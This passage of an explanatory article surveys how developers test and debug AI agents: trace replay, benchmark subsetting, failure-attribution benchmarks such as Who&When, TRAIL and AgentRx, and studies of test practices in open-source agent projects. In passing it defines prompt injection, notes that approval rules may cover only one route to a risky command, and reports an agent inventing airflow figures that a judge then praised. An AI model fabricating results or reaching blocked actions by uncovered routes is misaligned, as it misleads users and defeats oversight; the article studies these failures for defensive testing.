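Repeated calls are also hard to replay. If the agent looks up order 4417 before and after the refund, the correct results differ. A replay program that matches only the tool and its arguments could return the old result after the refund, leading the agent to proceed as if the refund had failed. To avoid this, the program needs to track what has already happened, which starts to make it a simulator.

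For agents whose behaviour changes a lot, a small simulated shop is therefore a better choice. It would have a copy of the order database and a fake payment service, and each test would start from the same snapshot. It could respond to a refund request for any amount. But building it and keeping it consistent with the real shop takes much more work than saving a trace.

If the shop does use replay, it shouldn't discard the runs that diverge. The remaining runs are those in which the new version behaved most like the old one, so their pass rate could stay stable even if the agent had become worse.

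The shop can also replay the model's responses instead of the tools'. This works well for checking changes to the surrounding program, such as the code that reads tool requests, and requires no model calls. It can't test the friendlier instructions, because the model wrote the saved responses under the old ones.

### Running fewer tests

A team can also save money by running only some of its tests. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing which tasks to run on ten public benchmarks. It used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark and checked how closely an agent's score on the chosen tasks matched its score on the full benchmark.

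Category Partition was the best method overall for estimating the score. It groups tasks by features such as task type, code repository and description length, then takes one task from each group in turn. The table compares it with random selection and with a method in which a language model picks the tasks that look hardest. It shows the median error, in percentage points, when an agent attempts 20% of the tasks.

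| Benchmark | Tasks attempted | Random | Category Partition | Hardest-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 100 of 500 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 25.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 48 of 240 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 26.5 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 9 of 45 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 10 of 50 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 62 of 307 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 29.3 |

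Category Partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO its error was more than three times that of random choice. A team can't know in advance which of these benchmarks its own tests resemble, so random choice is a safer default than it may seem.

Running GPT-5.2 Codex on all of SWE-bench Verified cost $225. With Category Partition the bill fell to $47, and the estimated score was off by 0.8 points. Nearly all of that saving came from running fewer tasks. Running a random 20% of the tasks cost about $45 for a typical agent.

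Choosing the tasks that look hardest gives a poor estimate of the overall score, but it finds more failures than choosing at random. On SWE-bench Verified, it found a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for a random choice. Hard tasks also take longer, so the 100 tasks cost $80 instead of $45. That is roughly $1.50 per failure, compared with $1.64 for random tasks, before a one-off cost of about $8 for the model that judged the tasks' difficulty. For a developer who needs failures to study, the method saves more time than money.

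Asgari and colleagues didn't rerun any agents, so their prediction errors measure how well some of the recorded results predict the rest, but not how much the results would vary in a second run. This variation could matter a good deal on TerminalBench 2.0, where about a third of the task-agent pairs had both passes and failures over repeated trials. The researchers counted such a task as solved if more than half of the trials passed.

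They also didn't test whether a subset can detect a change between two versions of an agent. If both versions attempt the same tasks, some of the error should cancel out, because an unusually easy selection would raise both scores. But a shop with only 50 test conversations should be wary of running just ten of them. On the airline benchmark, which also has 50 tasks, a random ten gave a typical error of 11 points, slightly more than the fall from 90% to 80% that the shop wants to detect.

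## Finding the step that caused a failure

After a test or complaint shows that a run failed, the developer needs to know what to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused the failure, or the agent that caused it if several worked together. But people use "caused" in several senses, and the step they identify can depend on which sense they use.

### Three candidates in one run

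In another invented run, a customer reports broken headphones and should get €80 back on her card. Until last month the shop gave vouchers for faulty goods, and the agent can still open a saved copy of the old policy.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order 4471, having mixed up two digits | Another customer's order |
| 2 | Looks up order 4417 | The right order |
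| 3 | Reads the saved copy of the policy | "For faulty goods, offer a voucher" |
| 4 | Asks for a photograph | A photograph |
| 5 | Checks the photograph | Damage confirmed |
| 6 | Requests an €80 voucher | "Error: voucher scheme closed" |
| 7 | Tells the customer that the shop can't compensate her | End of run |

The first visible error is in step 6, so an engineer who searches the trace for error messages will start there. Step 1 was the first mistake, but it did no harm because the agent corrected it immediately. Correcting step 3 would have made the run succeed, since an agent with the current policy would have refunded the money. Step 3 looks normal in the trace because the tool returned the requested document.

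Like step 3, step 7 could have saved the run, if the agent had looked for a newer policy instead of giving up. So the developer can delete the saved copy or tell the agent to check the current policy after an unexpected error. Either change would have prevented this failure.

### Who&When and TRAIL

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the third sense. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, with the earlier steps unchanged, turns the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts. The definition also allows the later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes even the mixed-up order number decisive, because a run with the right number and correct later steps will succeed. In practice, the annotators looked for mistakes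 serious enough to explain the failure.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their runs had at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, which is a team of five agents and had runs of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts on AI agents spent 84 hours reading the logs and choosing one agent and one step to blame for each failure.

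A predicted step counted as correct only if it exactly matched the experts' choice. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2%. On the short runs, a random guess would have found the step in 19% of cases, while GPT-4o found it in about 13% when it read the whole log at once.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the task of finding every error in a trace. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces, recording each error's location, type (such as a formatting error or an invented tool result) and level of impact. The traces came from a research agent working on GAIA questions and a coding agent working on SWE-bench.

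Joint accuracy, the strictest measure, required a judge to get both the span and the type right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the SWE-bench traces. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench traces, which were too long for them. Even a judge with a perfect score wouldn't identify the cause of a failure. In the voucher run, a TRAIL annotator might well mark steps 1, 3 and 7, and the developer would still have to work out which of them caused the run to fail.

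### Have newer models closed the gap?

Results on Who&When have improved but are still low. *FALAT* (2026) searches a trace by following the dependencies between steps. The table shows the share of runs in which each method found the exact step that caused the failure.

| Method | Short runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
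| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best version | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the GPT-4o figures average tests where the judge was given the correct answer to the research question with tests where it wasn't. But even the best method missed the labelled step in more than two-thirds of the long runs.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) also found low step accuracy for every model it prompted directly, and larger models were not clearly better. In one example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.5 billion, but both are tiny, so this is weak evidence about the largest models. On the long runs, closed commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

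In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave whole traces from TRAIL to three newer models. They then had one of them, GPT-5.4, judge each span separately.

| Judge | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 26% | 9% | 7% | 0.3% |
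| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 34% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

The newer models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier, even though the researchers excluded the 23 to 29% of SWE-bench traces that were too long for the newer models' context windows. In the span-by-span version, GPT-5.4 scores each model call and tool call from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the output follows the instructions. Separate checks look across the whole agent for problems such as repeated calls. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability.

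The evaluation comes from Deepchecks, a vendor that was testing its own framework, and its measure of location is generous. It is the share of flagged spans that annotators had also marked, so it doesn't count errors that the judge missed. Flagging GAIA spans at random would score about 39%, because annotators marked 383 of the 977. But 82% is still far above that, and the gap between the two uses of GPT-5.4 is too large for these objections to explain.

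So newer models alone haven't closed the gap. Better procedures have narrowed it, though they have helped more with listing errors than with finding the decisive one. GPT-5.4 is the newest model named in these results, and stronger models have come out since.

### AgentRx

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, try to find the decisive step by collecting evidence before asking for a judgement. Their program works in four stages:

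1. It converts the run into a common representation, a numbered list of steps with the agent, the tool and the content of each.
2. It has a language model write rules that the run should satisfy. Some come from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and apply throughout. Others come from the task and the steps so far.
3. It checks each step against the rules that apply to it, using ordinary code where possible and a language model otherwise. It logs every violation with the evidence.
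4. A language model reads the task, the run and the log. It chooses the first step whose violations can explain the failure, and assigns one of nine types of failure. It can overrule the log or return "inconclusive".

In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that the number must match the tool's response, counted the options again and logged the mismatch.

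The researchers tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs. Annotators spent 62.5 hours marking every failure in each run and then choosing the critical one, the earliest from which the agent didn't recover. The table shows how often GPT-5 found the exact step where the critical failure occurred, alone and as part of AgentRx.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx, best version |
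|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customers) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (incidents in cloud services) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Samples from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over an adapted version of a Who&When method, but the average improvement over GPT-5 alone in the table is about 19%. The best version also differs from row to row. On Flash, it used only a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the types of failure, without the log of violations, so the rules did not contribute to that small gain. The log helped most on τ-bench, the only one of the three main sources with a written policy.

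The judge can also mistake a real violation for the cause of the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. A safety filter blocked the run much later, at step 51, and AgentRx identified the block as the cause. AgentRx would probably make a similar mistake in the voucher run. Unless somebody gave it the shop's current policy, it would have no rule for flagging step 3 as a violation, and the log would point to the error in step 6.

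### Read, search or rerun

These systems combine or refine the basic methods in the table below. Zhang and colleagues measured the first three on the Magentic-One runs with GPT-4o. The fourth, a counterfactual rerun, is the experiment described in their definition.

| Method | Cost per failed run | Right agent | Right step | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace | 17,000 tokens | 57% | 4.4% | Loses its place in a long trace |
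| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 88,000 tokens | 36% | 7.9% | Blames an early mistake that did no harm |
| Choose the half with the mistake, then halve again | 35,000 tokens | 44% | 6.9% | Can't undo a wrong choice of half |
| Rerun with one step changed | Possibly hundreds of partial runs | – | – | Takes a lucky rerun for a cure |

Reading the whole trace is the cheapest method. In the AgentRx tests, it cost about 5 cents a run with GPT-5, compared with 18 cents for a version of AgentRx that writes all its rules at once. It helps a judge identify which agent caused the failure, but is much less helpful for identifying the exact step.

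**Searching in parts** keeps each question short but gives the judge less context. In the voucher run, a judge reading one step at a time could stop at the mixed-up order number. Repeatedly halving the run takes fewer choices than reading every step, but errors compound. A run of 32 steps takes five choices, so a judge that makes each one correctly 80% of the time will reach the right step in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵).

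Zhang and colleagues also tried using the whole log to identify the agent responsible for the failure, then searching only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens.

Judging every span without stopping avoids some of these errors, but a single span may not contain the evidence that something is false. In one trace published by Madvil and colleagues, an agent failed to find two airflow figures in a video and made them up. The judge gave one of the steps involved only 2 out of 5, but in its explanation it praised the agent for having "responsibly provided approximate values", so anyone who relied on the explanation would have missed the fabrication.

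**A counterfactual rerun** would test whether step 3 caused the failure by keeping steps 1 and 2, supplying the current policy and letting the agent continue. The rerun requires a test environment, because a recording doesn't include responses to actions the agent didn't take. Somebody also has to supply the right correction.

The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction, so the developer should restart from that point several times with it and several times without it. If 18 of 20 corrected runs succeed and only 2 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the old policy clearly contributed to the failure. Running 20 corrected continuations from every step of a 33-step run takes 660 partial runs, before any uncorrected ones. A more practical approach is to have a cheap judge propose two or three steps and rerun only from those.

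Reruns can also miss a cause. Suppose the shop's payment account had been frozen on the day of the voucher run. The old policy and the frozen account would each have been enough to make the run fail, so a developer who corrected one at a time would still see it fail and conclude that neither mattered. Testing corrections in pairs would find both causes, but a run of 33 steps has 528 pairs.

#### Planting the error

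Researchers can avoid some of this work by planting the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Liu and colleagues built the benchmark Who&When Pro by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own. *DeFA* (2026), which uses 300 of these runs, also notes that some have several acceptable attributions, so the planted step isn't always the only right answer.

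Training a small judge also saves money. One example is AgenTracer, which Madvil and colleagues describe as using counterfactual replay. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's builders trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. The model predicts the decisive step from the trace alone.

### When annotators disagree

Most of these accuracy figures depend on labels that people chose by reading the traces. The three experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own annotations, and they resolved disagreements about some of the uncertain cases by discussion. The final labels therefore record a consensus and don't show how often two experts working separately would have picked the same step.

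The other agreement figures don't show this either. Barke and colleagues report a very high average Cohen's kappa of 0.89 among three annotators on 30 runs, but it seems to measure agreement on the type of failure, not the step. TRAIL's reviewers changed a little over 5% of the spans they checked, but they were correcting existing labels instead of starting afresh. Fewer than a third of TRAIL's spans contain any error, so there was little to disagree about on most of them.

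Madvil and colleagues found a clear inconsistency in how one TRAIL trace was annotated. The agent kept passing badly formed arguments when it tried to scroll down a page. In steps 4 and 5 the annotation places the error at the tool call that failed, and in steps 6 and 7 at the model call that wrote the arguments. Because the annotation switches between the visible error and the step that caused it, a judge that consistently picked either one would lose points. A simple convention for which of the two to label could fix this.

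Some disagreements about which step caused a failure are harder to settle. Who&When and AgentRx both label a run in which Magentic-One had to find information in research papers. At step 3, the web-browsing agent couldn't open the documents, and Who&When labels this the decisive error. The coordinating agent then passed the job to a file-reading agent, which saved a paper in one place and tried to open it from another. AgentRx labels this the critical failure, at step 33.

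Barke and colleagues call this a flaw in the Who&When label, because the system had recovered from the first problem. I think both labels are defensible. If the browsing agent had opened the documents at step 3, the run might never have reached step 33. The two benchmarks define the cause differently, so a judge can't match both labels.

AgentRx's definition can also be read in two ways. Barke and colleagues call the critical step both the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover" and the first "unrecoverable" one. In the voucher run, the agent never recovers from reading the old policy in step 3, but it could still have recovered until step 7. Even if researchers agreed on one reading, they would still have to decide how to handle runs in which two faults were each enough to cause the failure, since no single step is the right answer there.

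### What a rough location is worth

A developer may not need the exact step, since even a rough location could save a lot of reading. Barke and colleagues' annotators took an average of 20 minutes per τ-bench run. In a survey by Moshkovich and colleagues, 77% of practitioners struggled to find the root cause of failures. On τ-bench, AgentRx's best version was off by an average of 3.8 steps, in runs with a median length of 36 steps. A developer who started reading at the predicted step would often be close to the right one.

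The case is weaker for Magentic-One. When GPT-4o read the whole log, it got within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of those runs. A random guess in a 33-step run would get that close about 31% of the time, because a window of five steps either side covers up to a third of the run. AgentRx's smallest average error on its Magentic-One runs was still 12.4 steps.

The time a rough location saves also depends on what happens when it is wrong. Suppose reading a whole run takes 20 minutes and checking the suggested part takes 5. If the suggestion is right 43% of the time, the developer needs about 14 minutes on average, provided they notice when it is wrong and read the rest. They may not notice if a wrong suggestion looks plausible. In the voucher run, a developer sent to step 6 could reasonably decide to reopen the voucher scheme for the agent, and the next customer would get a voucher instead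 of her money.

Attribution may be more useful across many runs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures, despite their poor accuracy on single runs. A team could use that result to decide which agent to work on first. Other totals could still be wrong, because adding runs doesn't correct a judge that regularly mistakes late symptoms for the cause.

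A developer can also test a suspected cause without settling what "the" cause was, by comparing repeated runs with and without the old policy.

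## How developers test and trace agents in practice

Researchers have tried most methods for checking runs and diagnosing failures on benchmarks or small demonstrations. Developers of working agents may use other methods, or none. So when people call the tools immature, they could mean that there are few of them, that they keep changing, that nobody has shown they work, or that hardly anyone uses them. Each claim needs its own evidence:

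| Meaning of "immature" | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Few tools | Counts of products and of what they can do |
| Unstable tools | Changing formats, version conflicts, broken integrations |
| Unvalidated tools | Experiments that measure whether a tool catches real faults |
| Unused tools | The tests in real projects, and surveys of developers |

### Many products, fragile connections

The claim that the field lacks tools is open to fair objection, and it is hard to defend for tracing. Dong and colleagues found 17 AgentOps tools in 2024, all of which offered tracing. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) lists several more products for scoring agents, including OpenAI Evals, DeepEval and Phoenix, and notes that the large development platforms from Microsoft, Google and Amazon increasingly include evaluation features.

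Besides recording and scoring runs, a developer needs to know whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one when both give varying results. Bhardwaj found that DeepEval, OpenAI Evals and promptfoo, which checks prompts, had no method for this, but he was promoting his own tool, and agentrial already has such a method.

There is better evidence that the tools are unstable. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agent traces were still under development when last checked, and connecting an agent to a tracing tool can be difficult. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,710 discussions from 1,575 agent projects on GitHub. Developers commonly had trouble integrating OpenTelemetry and the tracing tool Langfuse, usually because a module was missing or a setting was wrong. Version conflicts caused about a quarter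 of the technical problems, though the paper gives slightly different figures in different places. GPT-4 wrote the summaries behind these figures, and the researchers reviewed 500 of them by hand. The discussions end in July 2025, so developers may have fixed some of the problems since.

Frameworks also have bugs that a search for error messages would miss. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, classified 5,669 bug reports about five frameworks from January 2023 to March 2026. In 76% of them, the main symptom was incorrect behaviour rather than a crash. The researchers therefore recommend checking execution traces as well as testing for crashes. LangChain supplied 57% of the issues they started with, so the totals may largely reflect one framework. Bug reports also include only the failures that users noticed and reported, so they can't measure how often a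 framework fails.

### The tests in 157 projects

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects to find out which tests developers write. They searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", and added projects from curated lists and related repositories. As of May 2026, each project had to have at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It also had to use a language model, contain something a user could run, and let the model take actions such as running commands or editing files. Nearly half of the 157 projects were coding assistants or agents that automate software engineering.

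The researchers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded where the agent can act, what limits its actions, how developers test it, and how an ordinary action could lead to harm. Automated searches and a language model helped find relevant files, which people then checked. The researchers had to support every label with something in the repository. They revised the labels as they worked and settled disagreements by discussion, so they didn't measure how often two reviewers would independently agree.

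| Kind of test | Projects | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% | OpenHands checks that it cleans up old test environments |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | Browser Use checks that its agent can't open blocked websites |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% | Gemini CLI checks whether its agent chooses the expected tools |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% | oh-my-claudecode rejects file paths that contain hidden line breaks |

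In a prompt injection, a web page or file contains instructions that the user didn't write, and the agent follows them. The last two rows both mention adversarial and red-team tests, but the last row is much narrower.

#### Why the paper has two figures for the same gap

Only 5.1% of projects have prompt-injection or adversarial tests, so 94.9% lack them. The paper's table of gaps gives 97.8% instead because, according to its caption, each percentage covers only the projects affected by the problem. Dai and colleagues found a path from untrusted text to an agent's action in 45 projects, and 44 of those (97.8%) lack such tests. Similarly, passwords and keys were at risk in 155 projects, and 56 of those (36.1%) lack protection for them.

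The group of 45 projects looks too small to be a reliable basis for the prompt-injection figure. If only one of them has prompt-injection tests, the other seven projects with such tests must be outside the group, even though their developers evidently saw a risk. The researchers also found 119 projects whose agents could expose browser sessions, and any agent that reads web pages can encounter untrusted text. The safer figure to quote is therefore 5.1% of all projects.

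#### What the counts can't show

Dai and colleagues say they recorded whether projects had tests and safeguards, not how well they worked. A project with one outdated safety test therefore counts the same as one with a thousand good ones. A project with no public tests may still be tested in private. For example, OpenAI and Google may run unpublished tests on Codex and Gemini CLI, which are both in the sample.

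The safeguards are more common than tests aimed at the ways agents fail. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the user's computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had a sandbox, which confines the effects of a command. But an agent may be able to run the same command by several routes, and an approval rule may cover only one. For each risky route, the researchers recommend a test that fails if somebody removes the safeguard. For the refund agent, a developer could disable the check on refund size and see whether any test fails.

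### Which parts of an agent developers test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that Dai and colleagues cite, counted individual test functions instead of projects. It examined unit tests, which check small pieces of code, in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and the code that coordinates the work. Less than 5% went into the part that relies on the model for planning, and prompts appeared in around 1% of tests.

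The researchers give an invented example of a change that ordinary unit tests can miss. A user tells a smart-home agent, "It's too dark to read", and the agent turns on the lights. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks instead whether the user would like a lamp on. The unit tests pass because every tool still works. A test that sends the same request many times could detect the change.

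Tools made for testing output that varies, such as DeepEval, appeared in only about 1% of the test functions. Developers mostly adapted familiar methods, such as checking that a result contains an expected item rather than matches an exact answer. Hasan and colleagues suspect that many developers don't know about the newer methods. Cost could be another reason, since hundreds of runs with a real model cost much more than a unit test with a fake one, which is almost free.

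These percentages are compatible with the finding that half of projects have some kind of evaluation. A project with 500 small tests and one evaluation script that runs the agent on 100 tasks would count as having evaluations, though they make up a tiny share of its test functions. Such a script can also take much more work than a small test, so 1% of the functions can represent much more than 1% of the effort.

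*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study that Pan also worked on, in which only 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects dealt with security, performance, resilience or similar requirements. Most projects could still have at least one safety test, as Dai and colleagues found, even if such tests are a small share of the total.

### How many faults the tests catch

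In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined how effective existing tests were for a small sample of ten agents. They studied the "harness", all the software around the model, and focused on the code that depends on the model's output. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads a refund request and passes €80 to the payment tool. They measured how much of this code the existing tests ran, then planted small faults in it and counted how many the tests caught.

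| Agent | Tests | Model-dependent lines that tests ran | Planted faults that tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 595 | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | 489 | 54% | 35% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 28% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | 90 | 45% | 24% |
| PR-Agent | 478 | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 47 | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 75 | 5% | 4% |

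On average, the tests caught only about a third of the planted faults. All ten projects had at least 10,000 stars and a test suite that the researchers could run, so less popular agents may do worse. A score of 100% isn't realistic, because some planted faults don't change what a program does.

The table also shows that a project can have tests that still miss many faults. Dai and colleagues cite Browser Use as an example of good safety testing, with checks on blocked websites, private network addresses and password fields, but its tests missed three-quarters of the faults planted in its model-dependent code. OpenHands had more than four times as many tests as Kimi Code but caught far fewer faults.

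Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's result to reusable helpers. Its developers can use scripted conversations, fake models that return realistic tool requests, and small local servers that imitate outside services. These make it easy to test another situation. OpenClaw also has many fakes, but its developers have to put them together again for different tests. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a close look at only two projects, and OpenClaw has about five times as much code.

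The researchers also examined 700 points where the model-dependent code chooses between paths. Tests never reached half of them. Tests covered every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool requests, but only 18% of those about recovering from errors. In the refund agent, recovery code would decide what to do when the payment service times out, and a mistake there could refund the customer twice.

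In response, the researchers built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for untested harness code. Its tests detected only 43 of 250 known bugs from the agents' histories, but the best of four existing test generators detected 2. HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. These results are stronger validation than AgentTrace, AEVAL or AgentAssay has had.

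All this evidence comes from open-source code. Surveys could reveal more about what companies do in private, but the available ones are limited. Moshkovich and colleagues mostly surveyed people in research departments, and SAP, which sells process mining software, asked practitioners to rate its own dashboards.

### Four missing pieces

In an August 2026 position paper, Huo and colleagues write that the tools for testing agents "remain immature". They report no measurements of their own, but they are specific about what developers lack.

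Their first requirement is a set of reusable test doubles, or stand-ins for an agent's tools, that imitate both a tool's results and the way its description affects the model. If a developer changes the refund tool's description from "refund a faulty item" to "compensate a customer", the agent may start using it for late deliveries. Kimi Code's helpers show that a team can build good stand-ins for much of this. But a fake model follows its script regardless of the description, so testing the new wording requires a real model with a fake refund tool.

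The second requirement is a way to make assertions about repeated runs, for example that the agent checks the policy in at least 95% of them. AgentAssay and agentrial package existing statistical methods for this. The difficulty is paying for enough runs and grading them reliably.

Developers next need replay that is repeatable enough for regression testing. Better replay tools could detect when a new version of the agent departs from the recording and switch to a simulated shop at that point.

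The fourth requirement, connecting tests with traces, looks like the easiest to meet. Tracing platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse can show a developer that the agent skipped the policy check. Huo and colleagues point out that these platforms are usually separate from standard testing tools such as PyTest and JUnit, so developers rarely turn what they see in a trace into a permanent test. Language models don't require this separation. A test could run the refund agent, fetch its trace and fail if a refund comes before a policy check.

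*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) already combines traces, fake model responses and automatic assertions. Its evaluation consists of case studies, and the paper recommends a quantitative comparison of development with and without the method. The prototype relies on Amazon's interface for calling models, but according to the paper, moving it to another should require only limited changes.

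Even with all four pieces, a developer wouldn't know when to stop testing. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Code coverage helps developers test the harness, but two runs can execute the same lines of code and take very different paths through a task.

### Why the gaps remain

The tooling may be immature partly because the field is young. OpenTelemetry's group for generative AI started only in 2024, and XES took six years to go from an informal version to an official standard. But the field's youth doesn't explain why one popular agent's tests catch 71% of planted faults and another's catch 4%. Fake components and coverage measurements are much older than language-model agents, so the weaker projects could already use them.

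Rapid change explains more of the tooling's immaturity. Hasan and colleagues warn that today's tests may soon be obsolete because new protocols for tools and communication are appearing and designs for memory and planning are changing. They suggest organising tests around stable roles, such as tools, plans and triggers, instead of one framework's components. Tests tied to an agent's internals are most at risk. A test that checks that the customer receives one refund of €80 can survive a change of framework, because the shop's policy hasn't changed. Developers could therefore write at least some durable tests now.

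A third possibility is that people in related fields should be working together but aren't. Huo and colleagues describe defining an acceptable trajectory (the recorded steps of a run) as an open problem. Process mining researchers have worked on the same problem for business processes for years, for example with Declare, but none of the article's 40 references is to process mining research. There is some contact elsewhere, since SAP's researchers borrowed field names from OpenTelemetry and AgentLTL draws on Declare. Closer cooperation would save people from inventing the same methods twice, but it wouldn't tell a development team which rules to write, and the lack of it can't explain why so much ordinary harness code has no tests.

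The most pessimistic explanation is that agents' behaviour varies too much to specify. Xiong and colleagues' results partly support this. Tests covered every outcome for 50% of decisions based on explicit policies and 43% of those based on the contents of tool requests, but only 18% of those based on text the model had generated. Free text can take far more forms than a refund request with an order number and an amount.

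Yet all of these decisions are made in ordinary program code, which a developer can test with any model output they like, without running a model. If the model requests a refund of "eighty euros" when the payment tool needs a number, the developer can specify what should happen and check that it does. Variability makes it tedious to think of all the possible inputs, but the correct response is often clear. Variability is a more serious obstacle when the test depends on whether an e-mail is friendly, or whether a creative assistant's unexpected answer is a fault. Better tools can reduce the tedium, but people still have to define what counts as a good answer.

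### Would a model that reads traces be enough?

Another objection is that formal event logs may soon be unnecessary. A capable model could read the raw traces, answer the developer's question and write a test, without anyone first choosing cases and activities or converting the data to XES.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 20 agents, each with five test scenarios. Given an agent's code and raw traces, the method being tested has to write a program that evaluates the agent. The traces contain from 34 to more than 350 events. Some requests specify what to measure, such as whether a medical agent extracted the right terms, while others require the method to choose the measure.

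The objection is strong for a single run. A model can detect that a refund was €100 instead of €80, which the sequence L P R N would not show, and nobody has to write a converter for every format.

Large collections are harder to analyze. The models that read the Hugging Face transcripts made errors, and GPT-5.4 did much better on TRAIL when given one span at a time than when given the whole trace. At AgentPex's price of about 2 cents per run, a shop with 100,000 refund conversations a month would also pay roughly $2,000 to have a model read them all, and might have to pay again to answer another question. Once the shop has an event log, counting refunds issued without a policy check costs almost nothing.

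The model would also have to define cases and activities, as an analyst does. If its definitions differ next month, the count of unchecked refunds may change even though the agent hasn't. A model could reasonably do much of the work of building an event log, and perhaps remove the need for a standard file format. But the shop would still need to save the model's definitions and apply them to both months.
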